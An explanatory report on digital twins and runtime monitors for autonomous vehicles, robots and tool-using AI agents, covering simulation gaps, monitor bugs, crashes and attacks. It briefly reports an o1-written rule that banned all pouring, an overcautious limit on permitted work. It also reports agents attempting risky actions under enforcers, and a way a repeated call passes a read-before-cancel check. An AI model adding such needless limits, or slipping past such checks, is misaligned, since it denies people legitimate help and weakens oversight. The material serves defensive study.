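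Timing errors can make ε overstate the mismatch. Suppose the twin reproduces a drive perfectly, but half a second late. At 15 metres per second, the two cars are 7.5 metres apart, so ε is at least 7.5 metres. This exaggerates the error for a rule such as "always keep two metres from the wall", because both cars come equally close to the wall. The delay does matter if the rule has a deadline, since the twin may miss a deadline that the real car meets.

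*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses the Skorokhod distance, which accounts for errors in both value and timing. It allows small shifts in time between two traces and gives the worst remaining mismatch, in metres or seconds. Two traces that differ by one metre at a single point have a distance of 1, and so do two identical traces one second apart. If engineers know an upper limit on this distance, they can transfer a guarantee from the simulation to reality, provided they allow for the error in both the constraint's deadlines and its thresholds.

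The hardest part is determining ε. Engineers estimate it by comparing the twin with the machine, but the largest error in 20 dry runs doesn't limit the error in the next dry run, let alone in a run on wet leaves. Conformal prediction can turn past errors into a margin with a known failure probability, but only for runs of the same kind.

Decisions make this worse. If a pedestrian hesitates at the kerb, a difference of a few centimetres may make the car wait in the twin but drive on in reality. From then on, the two traces differ by more than any small ε.

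### What researchers have measured

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) mapped the research on this gap for automated driving in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They searched a database and found 4,195 publications in English since 2018. They removed 1,009 whose peer review they could not verify, then screened the rest and kept 235 studies that measure or narrow the gap for testing.

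Of these studies, 76% propose a way to narrow the gap, and the rest only measure it. The measurements fall into four groups: how similar the sensor data are, how the car drives, how its body and brakes respond, and whether it has a collision or other unsafe event. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one group, and three report all four.

A difference in the sensor data affects a safety test only if it changes how the car drives and that changes the verdict. More realistic images may not change how the car drives, while a tiny delay can change the verdict if the car was about to brake anyway. Measuring only the images isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Even the 61 studies may not have shown that one difference caused another.

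The mapping also concludes that adding something real to a test doesn't show that the result would hold in reality. Recorded camera images can show how well a program detects pedestrians in real pictures, but the recording doesn't change if the car brakes. A physical car that receives simulated images provides evidence about its steering and brakes, but not about its camera. In 55 of the 235 studies, researchers compared their results with a reference in which the scene, sensing and control were all real, and five of those 55 used only recordings.

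A simulated test can be wrong in two ways. If the car passes in simulation but fails in reality, engineers may release a dangerous car. If it fails only in simulation, they waste time on a fault that doesn't exist. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to run the same tests in both settings and report how often each error occurs. Two of the experiments in their mapping do much of this.

### Seven tests on a Californian track

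Fremont and his team built a twin of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In their scenario, a car running the Apollo driving software turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian.

They simulated 1,294 versions with different timings, and the car broke the rule in 2% of them. They then chose two unsafe versions, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were clearly safe. They ran these seven tests 23 times on the track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The table gives the robustness values in metres:

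| Test | Twin | Runs on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | −0.27 | −0.44, −0.26, 1.52, 3.69 |
| Unsafe 2 | −0.59 | −0.06, 0.74, −0.92, −0.26 |
| Marginal 1 | 1.55 | 4.70, 5.39 |
| Marginal 2 | 2.28 | 0.90, 5.51, 11.88, 5.55, 5.98 |
| Marginal 3 | 3.35 | −0.56, 3.86, 3.23 |
| Safe 1 | 2.95 | 0.29, 6.00, 5.35 |
| Safe 2 | 3.45 | 3.86, 6.50 |

The car broke the rule in five of the eight runs that the twin had predicted to be unsafe (62.5%), and hit the dummy in one of them. It kept the rule in 14 of the 15 runs that the twin had predicted to be safe (93.3%).

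The transfer rule would have settled none of these tests. In the first run of "Marginal 3", the real value was 3.91 metres lower than predicted, and the twin never predicted a margin that large. The Skorokhod distances between real and simulated drives ranged from about 5 to 11, which was also too large for the rule to settle any test. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their twin is not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

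But the twin was very good at finding dangerous situations. With its help, the testers found five breaches in eight runs. If the real car also broke the rule in 2% of all versions, eight runs chosen at random would most likely have included none.

The twin caused only some of the differences. Others arose because a person started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out and because the car's satellite positioning had small errors. The driving software also behaved differently from run to run. When the team simulated the same drive five times, the average Skorokhod distance between those simulations was as high as 3.67. A single simulated run can therefore be misleading even if the model is perfect.

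Such comparisons are expensive. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs.

### From full simulation to reality in four steps

The small-car experiment from 2025 shows which part of a simulation causes a wrong verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two driving programs. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering commands. The other found obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor and then planned a path around them. Each program drove in up to four settings:

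- in full simulation;
- in the real car, but with simulated sensor data;
- in the real car, with virtual objects added to the real sensor data;
- in the real car, with real obstacles.

On an easy track, both programs passed every run in every setting. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road in the harder tests:

| Program and test | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added | Reality |
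|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles near a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor program, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth-sensor program, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In full simulation, the camera network failed on a track where the real car had no trouble and passed in a room where the real car failed every time.

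To find the cause of the depth-sensor program's failures, the team gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The program then passed all eight runs in reality as well as in simulation. Its perception had caused the failures, which did not appear in simulation because the simulated sensor data were too clean.

Adding virtual objects to real sensor data gave the right number of failures in every test. This is encouraging, but the car, the room and most of the sensor data were real, so little could differ from reality. Each test also had only three to eight runs, using a model car in two rooms, and a full-size car in traffic may behave differently.

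### Two simulators, two answers

Engineers who can't afford track tests might compare two simulators instead. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) reports a comparison of two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, using a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. The team limited the scene to a straight road, one car and one pedestrian. A search program looked for dangerous situations in each simulator and found 400. The team then ran each simulator's set in the other.

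A situation counted as unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system had failed to detect them. Of the 229 unsafe situations found in PreScan, only 78 (34.1%) were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. Of the 236 found in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (89.8%) were also unsafe in PreScan. Most of the disagreement came from differences in how the simulators move the car and the pedestrian, rather than from detection. In 106 of the 151 PreScan situations that were safe in Pro-SiVIC, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other.

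Such a search favours borderline situations, where small differences change the verdict, so the simulators would probably agree more often on ordinary traffic. The team found only one condition that predicted failure in both simulators, which was the car driving faster than 72 kilometres per hour. An engineer with only one simulator would have drawn further conclusions that did not hold in the other.

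Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) supports this for a program that keeps a car in its lane. Its method prioritizes failures on which two simulators agree, and it predicted failures better than either simulator alone. But the researchers checked these predictions against a digital twin, not a real car. Two simulators can also share a mistake. If both leave out glare from a low sun, for example, their agreement is no evidence of how the program performs in that glare.

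### Narrowing the gap

The easiest remedy is calibration, in which engineers adjust the constants in a model until its output fits measurements. A model that fits measurements at one speed can still make wrong predictions at others. For example, the delivery robot takes 1.05 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. A delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared fit this result exactly, but so do a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 1.25. At 3 metres per second, the first pair predicts a stopping distance of 3.6 metres and the second predicts 3.9. To find the right pair, engineers have to measure stops at several speeds, and they should keep some measurements back to test the result. The small car's twin probably shows the effect of calibrating on too narrow a range of measurements, since its makers seem to have calibrated its steering on right turns only.

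Engineers can also rebuild real scenes from sensor recordings. For the GoMentum twin, they drove around the site and collected hundreds of gigabytes of laser scans, images and positions. The model included every bump and crack in the road. Despite this detail, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator's physics did not handle a slight slope correctly.

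Recorded traffic also doesn't react to the car under test. If a cyclist swerved to avoid the car that made the recording, the cyclist swerves in the replay too, even when the car under test has taken a different path. The 2026 mapping includes 28 studies that rebuild scenes or behaviour from real-world evidence. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a good match with the recording shows little once the car leaves the recorded path.

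The most common approach, with 56 studies, is to put real equipment into the simulation. In *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation*, a real vehicle drives on an empty test site while a "shadow" vehicle copies its movements among simulated traffic. The shadow copies the real vehicle, rather than the reverse, because a simulated vehicle can accelerate or turn more suddenly than a real one could. The real vehicle normally reports its position ten times a second, and between reports the software assumes that its speed and rate of turn stay constant. If the vehicle starts to brake at 6 m/s² just after a report, the shadow is three centimetres too far ahead by the next report, and any network delay adds to the error.

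That is accurate enough for most tests of braking and steering. But using a real vehicle removes only the simulation errors in the parts it replaces. When the small car drove with simulated sensor data, its movements were real, yet the camera network still failed all five runs that it had passed in the real world.

### How many simulated runs are enough?

Simulation is cheap enough for engineers to run a system millions of times, and a long series without a failure seems like strong evidence. Suppose the system fails in a share p of runs. The chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

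(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. The earlier figures for sensors, monitors and Auto GCAS use this standard rule.

It also explains why road tests alone can't show that a car is safe enough. If human drivers had one fatal crash every 150 million kilometres, an automated car would have to drive 450 million kilometres without one to show that it is no worse, and its software would change many times along the way.

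The bound on the failure rate applies only to the conditions in which the runs were done. In simulation, the depth-sensor program passed all eight runs on the difficult track, which gives an upper bound of 31% by the exact formula (3/n is too rough for so few runs). The real car failed in half its runs. This rate is above the bound, which was calculated correctly but only for the simulated car.

For the bound to apply to reality, the simulated situations must occur as often as they do in real use, and the simulated outcomes must match the real ones. Engineers can allow for shortcomings in both by adding up the ways in which the real system could fail. For the delivery robot, the sum might look like this:

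| How the robot could fail | Evidence | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| It fails in the twin too | 30,000 simulated runs without a failure | 0.01% |
| It passes in the twin but fails in reality | 300 tests run in both settings, none with this result | 1% |
| The twin never includes the situation | Engineers estimate that this applies to 2% of deliveries | 2% |

The total is about 3%. With 30 million simulated runs, the first line would fall almost to zero, but the total would still be about 3%, because the number of real tests and the coverage of situations limit how low it can go. The first two lines each hold with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. On the Californian track, one of the 15 runs that the twin predicted to be safe was unsafe. Even if those runs had been a random sample, the second line would be 28%.

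The rule also requires the runs to be independent. If the 30,000 runs are 100 different street scenes with 300 small variations of each, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent runs, and the first line rises towards 3%. An error in the twin can also affect all 30,000 runs in the same way.

Engineers also can't estimate how often a system will fail from situations they chose for being dangerous. In the GoMentum simulation, 2% of the versions were unsafe, but that figure doesn't show how often the car would endanger pedestrians, because the researchers picked the timings evenly from fixed ranges and real pedestrians' timings aren't spread that way. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that finding failures and estimating how often they occur require different evidence.

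When the twin is imperfect but tends to be right, it can still reduce the number of real tests. The mapping mentions a method called Sim2Val, which uses control variates, a standard statistical technique. Engineers run some tests in both settings and many more in simulation only, and then calculate

estimate = R + b(S_all − S_paired)

where R is the average real result, S_all is the average of all the simulated results, S_paired is the average simulated result in the tests run in both settings, and b is a constant that reflects how closely the two kinds of result are related. If the paired tests happened to be unusually easy, the term in brackets corrects for this. With many simulated runs and a correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real results, engineers need only about a fifth as many real tests for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.5, they still need three quarters as many.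 The method suits averages, such as the typical clearance, better than failures so rare that none occurs in the paired tests.

### When the machine changes

A twin that matches the robot at first may no longer match it several months later. Suppose worn brake pads reduce the robot's deceleration from 1.5 to 1.2 metres per second squared. The robot then needs 1.24 metres to stop instead of 1.05, and a twin that still uses the old figure underestimates the stopping distance by 19 centimetres.

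Slow changes are easy to miss because individual measurements vary. If the measured deceleration typically varies by 0.2 from stop to stop, one stop is not enough to detect a drop of 0.05. The average of 100 stops varies by only 0.02, so the same drop is two and a half times that variation and will probably be visible.

Updating the twin's braking figure every week keeps its forecasts accurate, but the twin can then no longer serve as a reference for a healthy robot. Its braking figure declines along with the real robot's, so comparing the two never raises an alarm. Engineers can avoid this by keeping two versions of the twin, one updated to match the robot and one that stays as the robot was when new. They can also monitor the braking figure itself, with a rule such as "the deceleration must never fall below 1.3".

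Sudden changes, such as a software update, a new camera or a new version of the simulator, can also make earlier comparisons out of date. Repeating all the real tests after every change would be safest but is rarely practical. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for methods that identify which conclusions a change affects, so that engineers repeat only the tests behind those conclusions. They propose comparing this approach with full retesting to measure how much work it saves and how many wrong verdicts it misses.

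Unlike software updates, changes in the surroundings aren't marked by a version number. An out-of-distribution detector may raise an alarm at the first snow, even if the snow changes no verdicts, and may miss a new kind of electric scooter that causes collisions.

### Predictions that could turn out wrong

A twin that adjusts itself after every measurement will always fit past data, so nobody will ever find it wrong. In *A digital twin should make a risky claim* (*Nature Physics*, 2026), De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues argue that the term "digital twin" is losing its scientific meaning. They would reserve it for models that researchers can update, test against interventions and show to be wrong.

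A prediction is a good test of the twin if it is precise and made before the measurement. "The robot will stop within five metres" is almost certain to be true, so confirming it reveals very little about the twin's accuracy. "With a ten-kilogram parcel, the robot will stop from 1.5 metres per second in 1.10 to 1.20 metres" could easily be false, so a correct result is strong evidence. Engineers should also record in advance which result would make them stop using the twin. Otherwise they may attribute a stop of 1.30 metres to a wet patch, adjust a constant and keep using the twin.

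Interventions matter because a model can fit normal operation for the wrong reasons. The two pairs of braking figures both predicted a stop of 1.05 metres from 1.5 metres per second, so repeating ordinary stops at that speed could not have distinguished them, but one deliberate stop at 3 metres per second would have. The small-car team made a similar intervention when it gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, which showed that perception had caused the failures.

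For a safety check, the most useful risky prediction is that the robot will narrowly clear an obstacle. If the twin predicts that the robot will clear a padded test obstacle by ten centimetres, and the robot repeatedly does, engineers learn far more than from a hundred runs with two metres to spare.

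## How do monitors and twins themselves fail, and how can they be attacked?

A monitor is a program, so it can contain bugs, receive its data late, run out of memory or lose power. These failures are easy to miss because a broken monitor may raise no alarm. An attacker can also cause many of them.

### Bugs in the monitor

The runtime monitor R2U2 has run on aircraft, spacecraft and robots, yet its code contained errors for several years. Aurandt, Jones and Rozier found them while writing proofs by hand, as they describe in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*. R2U2 splits a rule into parts and stores the results for each part in a queue. In the original design, a queue with room for only one result always appeared empty, so the monitor could never read that result. A later version gave every queue two spare places, which hid the problem without removing it.

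The team corrected the errors and rewrote the C program in Rust, a language that prevents a program from reading or writing outside the memory reserved for it. *Veloxity* (2026), on flight software for small drones, explains that such errors can corrupt a program's data or stop the program. It also notes that evidence about Rust in flight software is still limited.

Rust doesn't prevent every mistake. Aurandt and colleagues used Verus, a tool that checks Rust code against written conditions, and found calculations whose results could be too large for the program to store. In a finished Rust program, such a result normally wraps round, so adding one to the 32-bit integer 2,147,483,647 gives −2,147,483,648. A check for values above a limit would then miss the values furthest above it. The new version keeps the result at the largest number it can store and sets a warning flag.

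Verus verified the code for 25 of R2U2's operators. It could not check decimal numbers and some other parts of the code, and it did not cover the separate program that translates rules into R2U2's instructions. The team therefore also tested the future-time operators exhaustively.

### A new proof for each monitor

R2U2 is one fixed program that can read any rule in its language. Copilot instead generates a new C program for each set of rules, and any of these programs could be wrong. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents CopilotVerifier, which tries to prove each generated program correct. The proof shows that the rules and the C program start in matching states, and that if they match before a step, they raise the same alarms during it and still match afterwards. It follows that the two agree at every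 step, for any sensor readings.

The verifier exposed several bugs in Copilot, including memory errors and incorrect C code. In one, the function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 instead of 0 when the input was zero. A monitor that used this function to detect when a vehicle had stopped would never have detected a stop.

Scott and colleagues' proof still assumes that Clang compiles the C code correctly and that the code that responds to alarms doesn't overwrite the monitor's memory. For decimal numbers, the proof shows only that both versions perform the same operations in the same order. NASA's Langley Research Center used the verifier for drone monitors that warn of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite signal. The engineers also ran random tests to check that the monitors didn't crash or use too much time or memory.

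Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, avoids the need to compare two versions by writing the monitor for a robot that works beside people in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. The monitor uses distance, speed, contact force and an emergency signal to choose one of four risk levels, then selects the mildest action allowed at that level. The proofs show that the monitor never lets the robot carry on when the risk level forbids it. They don't cover the sensor readings or the choice of thresholds, so they would still hold if an engineer entered a stopping threshold of 10 centimetres instead of 100.

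### Late data and full memory

Suppose the delivery robot may enter a lift only after receiving permission. If the entry message reaches the monitor before the permission message, a simple monitor reports a violation that never happened. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) points out that messages arriving out of order can change a monitor's verdict even when nothing has failed.

The monitor in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) treats each gap in the messages as "unknown" and evaluates the rest, so it can report a speeding violation from one reading without waiting for earlier ones that are still missing. Holding all messages to sort them by timestamp would delay its alarms. Filling a gap never overturns an earlier definite verdict. The prototype handled hundreds to thousands of events per second, depending on the rule.

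This method needs accurate timestamps, which are hard to get when each machine has its own clock. If two drones approach each other at a combined 20 metres per second and their clocks differ by 50 milliseconds, the monitor's estimate of the distance between them can be wrong by a metre. *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (Koll and Abbas, 2026) presents a method for fleets without a shared clock and reports tests with up to 50 agents.

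Waiting for late results also uses memory. Finkbeiner and colleagues identify a large group of RLola rules for which a fixed amount is enough. Copilot rejects rules that need an unlimited history before it generates any code. R2U2 calculates the length of each queue in advance:

places = max(longest delay of the other parts − shortest delay of this part, 0) + 1

A monitor checking the rule "the door is shut now, and the robot reaches the ramp within 30 steps" knows the first part immediately but may wait 30 steps for the second, so its queue of door results needs 31 places. A queue of that size won't overflow during a run, provided the calculation and the code are correct.

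### Sharing a processor or a power supply

If the monitor and the main controller share a processor, an overload can delay both. Separate virtual machines keep a software crash from spreading, but they don't help if the chip fails or loses power. To keep working in those cases, the monitor needs its own chip and power supply, and so does any fallback controller it activates.

A monitor can run on separate hardware with little memory or computing power. On a small microcontroller with 48 kilobytes of working memory, the Rust version of R2U2 took between 2.5 and 8 milliseconds per time step on four sets of rules, or more than 100 checks per second. R2U2 can also run directly on a reprogrammable chip, as Rozier and Schumann (2017) describe in *R2U2*. These results show that running the monitor on separate hardware is practical, but they don't measure how many failures this prevents.

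A separate monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. Engineers can add a watchdog, a simple timer that starts the fallback if the monitor stops sending a regular signal. The monitor should send this signal only after completing a check, because otherwise the signal might continue after the checking program has frozen.

### Tempe, 2018: the check came too late and could not brake hard

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driving software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. At 45 miles per hour (72 km/h), the car was then roughly 100 metres away. It could have stopped in about 38 metres with the brakes assumed for the robot car in earlier examples.

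But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then later as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. According to *Blind Spot*, an article about the crash, the software restarted its tracking each time it reclassified her, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

The software checked for imminent collisions, and 1.2 seconds before impact it determined that braking within its permitted limits could not prevent one. Uber's design did not allow emergency braking merely to make a crash less severe, so the human operator had to take over. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. *Blind Spot* reports that the software alerted her one second after it detected the danger, 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

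Hard braking at 1.2 seconds would have been too late to avoid her, but with the same assumed brakes it would have reduced the speed at impact to about 37 km/h.

The car also had an independent safety system, fitted by Volvo at the factory to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars, and the NTSB found that the company rarely used its recordings to check whether the remaining operators were paying attention.

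Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its later software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, the sensors had supplied enough information, but the software failed to interpret and use it correctly.

### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong response to a collision

In October 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its collision check registered the impact but classified it as a side collision. The taxi was programmed to pull over after a side collision, so it drove about six metres with her underneath.

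Pulling over is often safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but here it was safe only if nobody was under or against the car, which the collision check had not established. A safer rule would keep the car still after any collision until a separate sensor or a person confirms that the space around and under it is clear.

### False readings and altered rules

An attacker can deceive a monitor without breaking into the robot, for example by faking satellite navigation signals. A sudden jump in position is easy to detect, but a slow drift may not be. Suppose the twin predicts the delivery robot's position from its wheel movements, then moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards the satellite reading. An alarm sounds if the prediction and the reading differ by more than one metre before this correction.

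The attacker shifts each satellite reading ten centimetres further to the left. The twin's position follows, and its difference from the readings settles at 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 metres, which is too small to trigger the alarm. After 100 readings, the twin's position is more than nine metres wrong. Engineers can catch this by keeping a second position estimate that doesn't use satellite data, such as one based on laser scans of nearby buildings.

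Attackers can also alter messages between the robot and its twin. They could replace the measurements so that a failing brake looks healthy, or change the advice the twin sends back. The standard defence is authentication, in which the sender adds a code calculated from the message and a secret key. If anyone changes the message, the code no longer matches. The message also needs a sequence number or timestamp, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine message and resend it later. Authentication shows who sent a reading but not whether the reading is true, so a satellite receiver that is receiving fake signals will still send its false position with a valid code.

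Changing one number in a rule or model can make a monitor raise its alarm too late. If an attacker changes the deceleration assumed for a robot from 1.5 to 3 metres per second squared, the calculated stopping distance falls from 1.05 to 0.68 metres. The monitor still works as programmed, but it raises its alarm 37 centimetres too late. Aurandt, Rozier and Jones (2025), in *R2U2 Playground*, warn that a monitor's usefulness depends heavily on its configuration, so engineers should protect these settings as carefully as the program. They can have the monitor accept only signed settings and, after every change, replay a trace that is known to break the rule.

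### Hiding the evidence

An attacker who can't forge messages may still be able to block them. Suppose two robots must never be in the same lift. The monitor receives a message that robot A has entered, but nothing from robot B. Either B stayed outside and had nothing to report, or it entered and the attacker blocked its message. The monitor has the same information in both cases, so if it must report "safe" or "violated" by a deadline, it will be wrong in one of them.

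Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove this for any rule of this kind that needs evidence from at least two machines. A monitor that must answer on time and never give a false verdict therefore has to be able to answer "unknown". Their design uses three mechanisms to determine when it should:

- Each machine numbers its messages. If numbers 7 and 9 arrive, the monitor knows that number 8 is missing.
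- Each machine regularly reports its highest number so far, because a missing last message would leave no gap.
- The monitor has its own clock and marks a machine as unavailable if these reports stop.

The monitor also timestamps each verdict with the last moment for which it has complete evidence from every machine. Otherwise, it could report no problems during the short time between an attack and the first missing report.

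Kekatos and colleagues tested this on a swarm of four vehicles whose missions a language model planned. The runs included nine violations, a lost message and a jammed vehicle. Separate monitors on each vehicle gave a false all-clear for all nine violations, because no vehicle had enough evidence by itself. An ordinary central monitor gave three false all-clears and the new design gave none. The new design gave one without the numbering and two without the clock. The regular reports took up less than 7% of the data sent, but leaving them out caused 25 false all-clears in 72 checks. To avoid false all-clears, the complete design answered "unknown" in 26 of 69 checks.

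The method assumes that the vehicles accurately report what they do. An attacker who controls one can make it number its messages correctly but leave out what it did. Detecting the omission requires an independent source, such as a camera in the lift.

### Watching a fleet of small devices

*Hybrid Hierarchical Runtime Verification for Edge-IoT Security* (Kekatos, Chintri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for attacks on networked devices at three levels. A program on each device classifies single events, such as a message too large for its buffer. A local gateway counts each device's events and raises an alert if, for example, it finds three oversized messages within 30 seconds. A cloud monitor compares devices and reports a coordinated attack if at least three of them cause such alerts within 30 seconds.

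The cloud level uses two monitoring tools, MonPoly and RTLola. MonPoly can express rules that compare devices, but its clock advances only when a message arrives, so it may never detect that the whole fleet has stopped sending messages. RTLola has its own timer and raises an alarm if a device causes an oversized-message alert and then sends no normal message for five seconds.

In a ten-minute test with 15 simulated devices, ten of them attackers, the cloud monitor reported 137 incidents, and every report named only attacking devices. Thirty of the incidents were alarms about silence. On average, an incident report came 1.7 seconds after the alert that triggered it.

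These results are weaker than they look. Twenty of the 30 silence alarms came from one device programmed to send oversized messages with long pauses, so they don't show how well the monitor catches an attacker who is trying to hide. The silence rule also starts only after an alert, so it misses a device that goes quiet before causing one. The test included only five harmless devices, and the researchers had tuned the thresholds to it. About 1% of events also disappeared before the first check because of how the programs shared a log file.

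### Proving which software is running

Attestation lets a computer prove that it is running the expected software. A protected chip signs a record of the digital fingerprints of the computer's files, and another program, the verifier, compares the fingerprints with an approved list. If an attacker has changed a file on the list, its fingerprint no longer matches.

The proof describes the computer at one moment, so it becomes less useful with age. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, studied an emergency vehicle that asks a roadside computer for a green light. The roadside computer checks the vehicle's identity and asks for the latest proof of its own software. It can then permit the request, or refuse it because a check failed, the proof is too old or the decision came too late.

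They used real attestation hardware and a simulated vehicle. In 95% of 50 measurements, a decision took no more than 0.56 seconds. Their rule is that the proof, when the computer decides, must be no older than the time the vehicle needed to reach the junction when it asked. The vehicle therefore has to ask from at least this distance:

distance = speed × (decision time + age of the proof at the request)

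| Age of the proof | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| New | 8 m | 17 m |
| 1 second | 22 m | 48 m |
| 2 seconds | 36 m | 78 m |
| 10 seconds | 147 m | 323 m |

Nikou and colleagues tried 60 combinations of distance, speed and age. The system could grant a green light in 46 of them with a new proof every two seconds, but in only 24 with one every ten seconds, the longest interval their verifier allows.

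The losses come mostly from the choice of rule. Nikou and colleagues calculated these figures from the 50 measurements, which they made without extra network traffic. None of those decisions took longer than 0.62 seconds, and the vehicle always had at least 0.65 seconds to reach the junction, so all would have arrived in time. With a fixed age limit of three seconds, all 60 combinations would have passed at the two-second setting, based on the same measurements. A vehicle closer to the junction doesn't obviously need a newer proof, since the risk that someone has altered the roadside computer doesn't depend on where the vehicle is. Nikou and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is a policy choice and that a fixed one is equally possible.

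In tests on the hardware, the system refused an unregistered device and detected a changed file on the roadside computer. But the verifier and the program that made the decision both ran on that computer, so an attacker who controlled it completely could ignore the failed check and grant the request. To prevent this, the verifier could run on another machine, or the traffic light could obtain the result itself before changing. The check on the vehicle is even weaker, because its device has no protected chip and an attacker can copy its hardware address and fingerprint.

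### Alarms as a weapon

A system that stops whenever something is wrong gives attackers an easy way to stop it. They could hold a cardboard figure in front of the delivery robot, or jam its radio until the monitor's verdict is "unknown". In the traffic-light study, flooding the network raised the average decision time from 423 to 539 milliseconds, although the second figure comes from only seven measurements. The slowest took 656 milliseconds, just too long for a vehicle that sends its request from 20 metres away at 110 km/h. The researchers did not carry out an attack, but they calculated that decisions five times slower would reduce the number of workable combinations from 46 to 27. An attacker could therefore make the emergency vehicle wait by slowing decisions, without forging anything.

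Ignoring "unknown" would be worse, because an attacker could then hide a violation by jamming the radio. A better design lets the delivery robot slow down and continue without the twin's advice, as long as its on-board monitor can still measure distance and speed. The robot should stop if those measurements are missing too, or if they show a danger. This keeps a radio jammer from stopping the whole fleet, although an attacker with a cardboard figure can still hold up one robot.

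## Do these methods work for AI agents that use software tools?

Some autonomous systems act only through software. An airline's customer-service agent, for example, may be a language model connected to programs, called tools, that look up, change and cancel bookings. The model writes a tool call, such as "cancel reservation RES123". The tool carries it out and returns a result, which the model uses to choose its next call.

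The parts of a runtime monitor apply almost unchanged to AI agents that use software tools. The trace is the sequence of tool calls and results, and a constraint might be "read a reservation before cancelling it". An enforcer sits between the model and its tools and checks each call before it takes effect. Because this constraint applies to each reservation separately, the enforcer keeps a list of the reservations the agent has read.

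Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel RES123. In one run the agent gets the number right, and in another it swaps two digits:

| Step | Allowed trace | Blocked trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads RES123, and the enforcer adds it to the list | The agent reads RES123, and the enforcer adds it to the list |
| 2 | The agent tries to cancel RES123, which is on the list, so the enforcer lets the call through | The agent tries to cancel RES132, which is not on the list, so the enforcer blocks the call |

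In the second run, the enforcer sends the agent the reason it blocked the call. The agent can then read RES132 and find that it belongs to someone else. But if the agent still tries to cancel RES132, the enforcer will allow it, because the agent has now read the reservation.

Some of this is easier for software agents than for robots. The enforcer receives the exact text of every call, without sensor noise. A booking also stays the same while the enforcer works, whereas a car keeps moving. Blocking a call usually leaves everything unchanged, so the agent rarely needs a fallback controller. The hard parts are writing the rules and getting the agent to finish its task after a block.

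### Checking each call before it runs

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for such rules. Each rule has an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. In one example, the event is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a preset action or make the model reconsider. Checking a rule takes a few milliseconds, while the paper's code-writing agent takes about 25 seconds per task.

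They gave that agent 750 risky instructions, such as posting sensitive files online. It tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. Of the 89 that the rules let through, 58 were supposed to contain one of two kinds of bug, but the agent had written them without it. Excluding those, the rules flagged 91%. The rules did badly on programs that leak secrets indirectly, for example through timing, and flagged only three of 25. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

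Wang and colleagues used 12 rules to stop an agent in a simulated household from carrying out dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The agent completed none of these instructions, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. But the researchers wrote the rules for the kinds of danger in the test, so the result doesn't show how well the rules would work against a danger nobody had listed.

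They also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write household rules. About 96% of the alarms these rules raised were correct, but the rules missed 29% of the dangerous cases. One rule banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Some of the rules o1 wrote for the code-writing agent protected only the files named in the examples o1 had received.

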